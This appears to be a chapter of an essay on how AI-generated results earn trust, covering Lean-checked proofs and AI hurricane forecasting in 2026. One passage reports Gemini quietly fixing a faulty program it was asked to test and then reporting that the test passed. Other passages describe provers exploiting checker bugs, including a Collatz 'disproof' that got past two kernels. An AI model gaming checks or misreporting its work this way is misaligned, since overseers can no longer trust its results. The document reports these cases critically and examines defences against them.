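The AI-assisted counterexample that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was also easier to check than to find. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends two different inputs to the same output if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check the counterexample by confirming that its determinant is a nonzero constant and that two particular inputs give the same output. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of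 Mathematics* notes that the difficult part was finding the example among so many possibilities. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a formal check in another proof assistant, Isabelle, took less than a day.

Mechanical checking can still need a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, it asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the 13 million lines of Lean. He writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena, that his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he could compile it on a machine that Anthropic gave him access to, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

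Lean's kernel checks a proof without relying on the prover's judgment, whereas a longer search by KataGo still relied on the network that had wrongly evaluated the ring of stones.

### From the four-colour theorem to certificates

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a large number of cases and had a computer work through them. The result started a long debate about whether an argument that no human can survey is a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to complete a formal proof that covered both the human argument and the computer's part.

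Thomas Hales had a similar problem with the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. His 1998 proof also depended on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to formalise the proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code.

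Some programs produce a certificate along with their answer, a record that a simpler program can check. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A successful colouring is its own certificate, since anyone can test it. To show that no colouring exists, the program had to record how it ruled them all out. The record took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, but a separate program checked it. *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (2026) uses Lean's kernel to check a computer-generated certificate for a problem in number theory.

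### Training a prover against the checker

A proof checker can also train an AI system, because it can grade millions of attempts without human help. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned this way:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. One informal problem can yield many formal ones, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the final number as 80 million.
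2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, using the method with which AlphaZero had learned chess.
3. Lean checked the results.
4. Each verified proof became training material, which made AlphaProof better at harder problems.

For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it and trained on those until it could solve the original. Mistakes in the translation probably did little harm, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be correct.

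Lean graded AlphaProof's proofs, so training could not reinforce AlphaProof's mistakes the way self-play reinforced KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones. But training a prover to satisfy a checker also rewards it for exploiting any bug in the checker.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

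AlphaProof Nexus, presented in May 2026, combines AlphaProof with general-purpose language models. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the language models write proof outlines that compile but still have gaps marked "sorry". They revise the outlines in response to Lean's error messages and can hand individual gaps to AlphaProof. The search ends when no gaps remain and the proof passes validation.

Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to 张 (2026) in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题*. A much simpler version, built mainly from a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computing power for the harder ones. Specialised provers may therefore matter less as general models improve.

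Success rates of 3% and 9% would be alarming if people had to take the system's answers on trust. With a checker, they mainly affect how many attempts are needed. Suppose a prover makes a million attempts, of which 30,000 are correct. A referee who accepts every correct proof and one in ten wrong ones would accept 97,000 wrong proofs, so only 24% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A checker that accepts every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones would accept about one wrong proof, so over 99.99% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

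People who formalise proofs use AI tools that they consider unreliable. Collins, Frieder and colleagues surveyed 31 people in late 2025 for *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026). Of those who used AI at least sometimes, 73% complained that it was unreliable. In a separate experiment, seven people each formalised three problems with AI tools and three without. Access to the tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points. The sample is tiny, and the tools are now out of date.

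### Automated provers in late 2026

By April 2026, two provers had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports. Since then, AI systems have written formal proofs longer than anything people had produced:

| Formal work | Written by | Lines of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
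| Kepler conjecture | Hales's team | about 500,000 | 20 work-years |
| Mathlib, Lean's shared library | over 700 contributors | 2.5 million | nine years |
| Counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, June 2026 | OpenAI's Sol, with human steering | 1.2 million | three weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | an internal Anthropic model | 13 million | 11 days |

Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI systems often write long-winded code. Hales mentions a 500,000-line proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that later editing cut to 200,000 lines. But the speed is new. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while he was still working on his own.

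Both of those theorems already had informal proofs, which the AI systems translated into Lean. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, that he had found by working with Claude. According to Liu, Alpöge released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper.

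Provers are also useful for checking software. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

### A five-minute check

In July 2026 Buzzard checked an AI-generated answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck without reading the argument. He describes this in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

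The question generalises a basic fact about groups. On a clock with four hours, moving the hand forward by the same number of hours four times returns it to its starting point. More generally, in a group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for certain objects in algebraic geometry called group schemes, which also have a size, or order.

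On 11 July a mathematician whom Buzzard calls Akhil told him that OpenAI's Sol had found a counterexample, and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a version in Lean. Four hours later, Akhil had a 1,076-line file written by Anthropic's Fable.

Lean is also a programming language, and malicious code could delete the files on a computer. Buzzard therefore first scanned the file to make sure it contained only theorems. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm three things:

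1. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib. If the file had defined its own version of a group scheme, the word could have meant something else. People had already checked Mathlib's definitions carefully.
2. The statement said that a counterexample exists. The file's example was a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule for n = 4.
3. The proof compiled on his laptop, so Lean had accepted every step.

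Buzzard writes that at that point he knew they had a counterexample. He did not need to know how often Sol makes mistakes or whether Fable had understood Sol's argument. If Fable had misunderstood it but still found a valid proof, the theorem would still be true.

Reading the PDF would have taken Buzzard much longer, and he would have learned less. At a workshop that had ended the day before, an AI tool had found a false claim in another AI-written PDF, an exposition that Buzzard had commissioned and read without noticing the error.

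The check was quick partly because the statement was short and Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. When a theorem needs thousands of lines of new definitions, someone has to read those too, because a formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He does not consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it. That is a reasonable standard for understanding a theorem, but a check that anyone can repeat is a better reason to believe one than most appeals to authority, including the usual appeal to a journal's referees.

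### AI proofs without a formal version

Many AI-generated proofs still come only as ordinary text. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, fewer than half of which included any Lean code. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. None of the three had a Lean version. Three withdrawals are too few to compare error rates, but Lean's kernel catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

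Some mathematicians do read such proofs. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, says he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent. Shi and colleagues found that language models tend to get the same questions wrong, which supports his caution.

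Liu and his collaborators have automated part of this routine with OSVerify, in which one AI agent suggests possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. They report that it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI manuscripts they discuss. In another paper, it found an error that three leading AI systems had missed in 12 rounds of review. The tool's developers chose these examples, which don't show how many errors it misses. An informal review that finds no errors is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than a kernel's acceptance of it.

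Other mathematicians now produce the formal version themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes having AI models translate his papers into Lean and then checking that they have stated the results correctly. He learned enough Lean for this in about ten hours of classes. In February 2026 the process was difficult and the code was very poor, but both have since improved greatly. More than a dozen colleagues in his field have also verified papers. A paper of over 100 pages may have five or six largely separate parts, and once Lean has accepted one, he can take more risks with the others.

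In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject this whole approach. They argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that mass-produced proofs use up the limited attention this requires. Their worry about attention is justified. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich notes in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026) that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have roughly doubled in two years, partly because of AI. But limited attention is also an argument for Buzzard's rule, which let him reserve his attention for a result that had already passed the checker.

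## Mathematics: what a checked proof still leaves to human judgment

Once Lean has accepted a proof, it no longer matters how reliable the prover is. But four other things can still be wrong:

| What can be wrong | What happens then | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | The proof is valid but proves a different theorem | An expert reads the statement |
| The definitions it uses | A familiar word such as "group" means something else | Use Mathlib's definitions and read any new ones |
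| The axioms | The proof assumes something it should have proved | Have Lean list the axioms |
| The checker | It accepts a false theorem | Run other checkers, written separately |

The first two checks need a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to say, while the last two mostly involve running programs.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem

A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not say what the mathematician meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose. It imitates the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A simplified version looks like this:

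```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The second line requires primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this would mean p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean sets any subtraction that would go below zero to 0, and the condition only requires p + q to be at most n. The last line uses 3 and 3, which works for every n from 6 upwards. For n = 20, the proof relies on 6 − 20 being 0.

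Six checkers accepted Karazoupis's theorem, correctly, since the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and its sum matched the target only for 6.

A missing or contradictory condition can cause the same problem. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so a statement that doesn't exclude division by zero may have an unintended meaning in that case. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives a theorem that appears to show that primes are odd. The theorem assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is true but applies to no prime.

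Some mistakes are harmless because they make the statement false. On Xena, Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail and probably discover the error.

Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, because a prover is likely to succeed on those statements. Suppose a team formalises 1,000 open problems and accidentally makes ten of them trivial. If an AI system solves those ten and 2% of the rest, it produces about 30 valid proofs. A third of them are of misstated problems, even though only 1% of the problems were misstated. Mathematicians should be more suspicious of an easy success when the real problems are harder, because the system will solve fewer of them and the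 misstated ones will make up a larger share of its proofs.

### Mismatches in practice

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. In around 38 of these cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

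A formal proof can also match the theorem but not the written argument. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with its Lean version and found that they do not correspond. If an AI system only has to produce code that Lean accepts, it can change the argument.

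Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But to find out whether a theorem is true, a mathematician needs a faithful translation only of its statement, and can usually check that by reading it. A mismatch between the written proof and its Lean translation matters to someone who studies the written proof believing that Lean has checked it.

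Software has the same problem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes an experiment with an early version of Google's Gemini. The experimenters gave it a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test that would try the program on many inputs. Gemini corrected the program, ran its test on the corrected version, and reported that the test had passed. A formal proof about the corrected program would have been just as useless as this test to someone looking for bugs in the original.

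### When the statement itself is thousands of lines long

If Mathlib lacks the definitions that a statement needs, reading the statement can become the main work. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, even without a proof.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter, including those of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic, take up about 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

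The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so a valid proof rules out some errors in the definitions. If someone had accidentally defined a different group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so an expert looking for errors should concentrate on definitions that include too much.

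### How people and AI formalise proofs together

In the small experiment by Collins and colleagues, AI tools raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). A formalisation counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. The tools had no clear effect on how long people took.

Five of the seven participants did most of the work themselves and used AI to complete lines of code or find results in the library. One participant, who had little experience with Lean or mathematics, handed most of the work to AI and solved only one of six problems. Another combined many tools, for instance using one to suggest library results and another to rewrite code. Nobody solved the hardest problem, even with AI.

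One inexperienced participant is not enough evidence that delegating causes failure. The researchers also ran the study before AI agents that write and run code by themselves became popular, and people now delegate much more. Taylor, for example, has AI models translate whole papers and mainly checks whether they have stated his results correctly. This still fits what most of the study's survey respondents wanted. Two-thirds of those who answered the question wanted to keep control of the overall direction when they used AI, and about 15% never wanted to use it.

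### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Kumar's proof was wrong, even though it had no gaps marked "sorry" and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, accepted it.

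*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

The copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. Kumar's proof used a faulty expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

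If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. That calculation applies to honest mistakes but not to a proof that someone has built to get past both checkers, just as KataGo's good record in ordinary games didn't predict how it would do against the adversary's ring strategy.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, questions whether checking proofs with a second program is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also suggests that storing complete proofs for rechecking is a burdensome safeguard that can itself fail.

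Two days later, de Moura reported better results for the second checker, nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker had saved anyone from a false theorem in normal use. But mathematicians now have to worry about deliberate searches, and nanoda helped in this one.

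For years, people found very few such bugs, but the number rose suddenly in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner attributes the rise to AI models that are good at finding them. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone explicitly asking it to.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts also holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The guarantee covers both mistakes in con-leche's code and possible flaws in Lean's logic.

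Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is a little circular. This could cause a wrong verdict only if con-leche had a real fault and a bug in the kernel had let through a false proof about it. A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also cause a wrong verdict. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in the language Rust, which is very unlikely to share such a bug.

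Since October, Lean has included four additional checkers, and users can run all of them with one command. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

Adding more proof checkers doesn't help if the theorem itself is stated wrongly. Lean users have a tool for this problem called Comparator. Someone writes the intended theorem in a separate file, using only Mathlib's definitions and leaving out the proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that theorem and whether it uses any extra axioms. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, users argue for publishing such files as standard targets, so that everyone can see if a prover has changed the theorem. A person still has to read the file, but it may be only a few lines long even when the proof has millions. Comparator also depends on the underlying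 kernel, and according to the release note from Lean (2026), the July bug worked even against Comparator.

### How the Riemann hypothesis proof won acceptance in a day

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, guesses that the proof's 17 million lines are more Lean code than people have ever written. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof by the next afternoon, sooner than anyone could have read it.

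The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero are closely tied to how the primes are spread out. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the claim that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The definition has to exclude the negative even numbers, because the zeta function is zero there and the statement would otherwise be false. It also excludes s = 1 as a precaution. The function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns it a nonzero value, so removing this exception would not change whether the statement is true.

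Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this definition, and Alpöge's proof used it unchanged. Because the definition comes from a shared library, Claude could not have made the problem easier by altering it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks with Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times:

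| Time (UTC), 20 November | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has rechecked every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the complete proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the proof and confirms that it proves the intended statements |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean, another checker, accepts every file |

The proof used only the three standard axioms. An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. He published the missing verdict and the exceeded limits along with the successes.

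At 13:55 the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file, and a second comparison tool had also confirmed that the theorem was the one stated in Mathlib. The checkers worked on the exported file, which contains no code that could interfere with them. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were 99% certain after years of work.

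The release also proves versions of the hypothesis for related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's release supplies these statements itself, so they need a closer look than the one from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, changing < to ≤ would include actual zeros off the expected line and make the statement false. The release uses < in both places.

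### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson reports in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

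The proofs were harder to read than to check. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a blogger who found that most of OpenAI's October papers were difficult even for experts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The blogger expected people to read the proofs, repair them where necessary and write more enlightening versions, all of which would take time. He also thought that Lean's good track record came from easier circumstances, and expected people to find more bugs in Lean.

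### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

Hales cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can rely on it. A checked proof provides this even if nobody can follow it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition without reading any of the 17 million lines. They can also stop looking for a counterexample.

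The counterargument is that mathematicians read proofs for the ideas. A proof may contain a method that solves other problems, and readers can't learn that method from a checker's verdict. After the Riemann proof passed, Sutherland told Scientific American that much work remained to understand its details and that he was looking forward to it (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

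Some mathematicians fear that the incentives now favour skipping this work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers were using Lean as a time stamp to claim theorems before explaining them properly. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the Navier–Stokes equations, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do "lasting damage". Buzzard, one of the seven signatories, was nevertheless happy to believe the answer to Grothendieck's question without reading the argument. The two positions are consistent because he needed only a yes or no about one theorem, whereas other people must be able to build on a library of formalised mathematics.

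A checked proof justifies believing a theorem, provided that someone competent has read the statement, but it isn't enough to make the theorem's ideas available to anyone else. Understanding the proof is also a safeguard, because a person who can follow the argument is likely to notice if it proves something easier than the intended theorem. For a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement runs to thousands of lines, that may be the best check available.

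AI can help with understanding too, as Fortnow's request to Claude shows. But Lean checks only the formal proof, not an explanation in ordinary prose, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the explanation describes the same argument.

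## Hurricane forecasting: trust earned storm by storm

A forecaster can't check a five-day hurricane track prediction before issuing it, but five days later everyone can see where the storm went. By then, the forecaster has issued about twenty more predictions. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of quick, clear feedback necessary for sound intuition. With the same feedback, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center learned within a season that a new AI model from Google DeepMind was predicting storm tracks at least as well as they were, and often better.

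### How the Center makes a forecast

Every six hours, the Center forecasts the position of a storm's centre and its intensity (maximum sustained wind) at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, with guidance from many models. Physics-based models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models rely on how past storms behaved in similar places and seasons. AI weather models start from current conditions, as the physics-based ones do, but apply patterns learned from decades of weather records.

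The large physics-based models usually finish too late for forecasters to use in the current forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) give the example of the GFS, the National Weather Service's global model, in *Forecast Verification Report*. Its 12:00 run isn't ready until about 16:00, an hour after the Center has released its 12:00 forecast. So forecasters use the 06:00 run and shift its track to match the storm's actual position at 12:00.

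A consensus forecast combines several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Suppose two models each have a typical position error of 50 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). If their errors are independent, the average of the two has a typical error of about 35 nautical miles, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 43 nautical miles.

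A plain average of two models can be less accurate than the better model alone when that model is much better than the other. With independent errors of 40 and 80 miles, the average is off by about 45. Giving the better model 80% of the weight reduces the error to 36. The Center's corrected consensus, HCCA, similarly combines models according to their past performance, and it also tries to remove their usual biases.

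In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI models can improve a consensus forecast even when they are no better than the other models, because they make different kinds of errors. But those errors are not fully independent of the errors in physics-based models. AI models learned from datasets that physics-based models helped create, and an inaccurate estimate of the current weather can cause errors in both.

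### How the Center keeps score

After a storm, the Center's analysts reconstruct its path and strength, which they call the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best track. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill by comparing the error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

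The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and how earlier storms moved. For the Atlantic in 2025, its average error two days ahead was 190.6 nautical miles. The official forecasts were off by an average of 53.4, which gives a skill of 72%. When the Center compares models, it includes only the cases that every model forecast, so no model gets a better score by missing a difficult storm.

Past errors also determine the width of the cone on the Center's public maps. For each forecast time, the forecasters draw a circle large enough to contain two-thirds of the official errors from the previous five years. For 2026, the five-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 200 nautical miles. The cone is therefore calibrated on average, as long as new errors resemble the old ones. But every storm in the same ocean gets the same circles, so the cone can't flag unusually doubtful forecasts the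 way AlphaFold's pLDDT flags doubtful parts of a protein.

### The record of DeepMind's model

DeepMind's model can show how uncertain the forecast for a particular storm is, because it produces many scenarios from the same starting conditions. It produced 50 scenarios per storm in 2025 and now produces 1,000. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms.

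DeepMind launched the model on a public website in June 2025. The Center began using AI models in its operations later that month, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The table shows average track errors in nautical miles for the 2025 season, from Cangialosi and colleagues. DeepMind's figures are for the average of its scenarios.

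| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official ones from one to three days ahead. The verification report calls the model slightly better, which seems too modest, since the official forecasts' errors were only 5–14% smaller than their five-year average. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage was largest at four and five days.

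One season is a small sample. The five-day averages come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and consecutive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The model was also unavailable for the first storms of the season. Its advantage appeared at different forecast ranges in the two oceans, which suggests that it was partly luck.

The model had no clear advantage in forecasting intensity. In the Atlantic, its average error was within 1.5 knots of the official forecasts' average error at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate at every lead time, by up to 2.7 knots.

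The 2026 season makes it much less likely that the track results were luck. Through 6 September, the model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and roughly matched them on intensity. Michael Lowry reports these results in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. HCCA, the corrected consensus, has been best on intensity.

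A paper in *Nature* in August 2026 reported tests of the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Several experts from the Center are co-authors, including Cangialosi, who also co-wrote the verification report. This overlap is a limited concern because scoring mostly consists of measuring distances, which takes little judgment, and the Center has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often a model beats its own forecasters.

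### Following the model and departing from it

Forecasters can see the model's output before they issue a forecast, although in 2025 the output of some AI models did not always arrive on time. If forecasters' track forecasts are still less accurate than the model's, they would have been more accurate on average by copying the model.

Forecasters had good reason to be cautious about the model in 2025, because it had no record in live use and they could not have known in July how the season would end. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of testing and building trust. In 2026 the Center added the model to some of its consensus aids.

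Forecasters also want the official forecast to be stable. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county can't order an evacuation in the morning, cancel it in the afternoon and order it again at night. Forecasters therefore adjust the official forecast gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability.

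Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, shows the trade-off. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average track error, but its predictions of Lowell's position at closest approach jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner than the model had.

Following AI guidance worked well with other storms. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. Hogsett says AI models indicated its likely track and strength very early. Four days before landfall, the official forecast was only 11 nautical miles off, according to slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency. Hogsett adds that traditional models did better on some other storms.

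Before Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin. But Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

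Forecasters may also have information that a model lacks. According to Brown, an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Those data could help forecasters predict rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models the Center compared them with. But DeepMind's model was available for only one of those three seasons, so this is weak evidence that people still do better.

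Trust in one AI model, or in one of its outputs, may not carry over to another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' (ECMWF) own AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. Forecasters therefore need what Lee and See call specificity, which here means taking the model's track seriously and ignoring its wind speeds.

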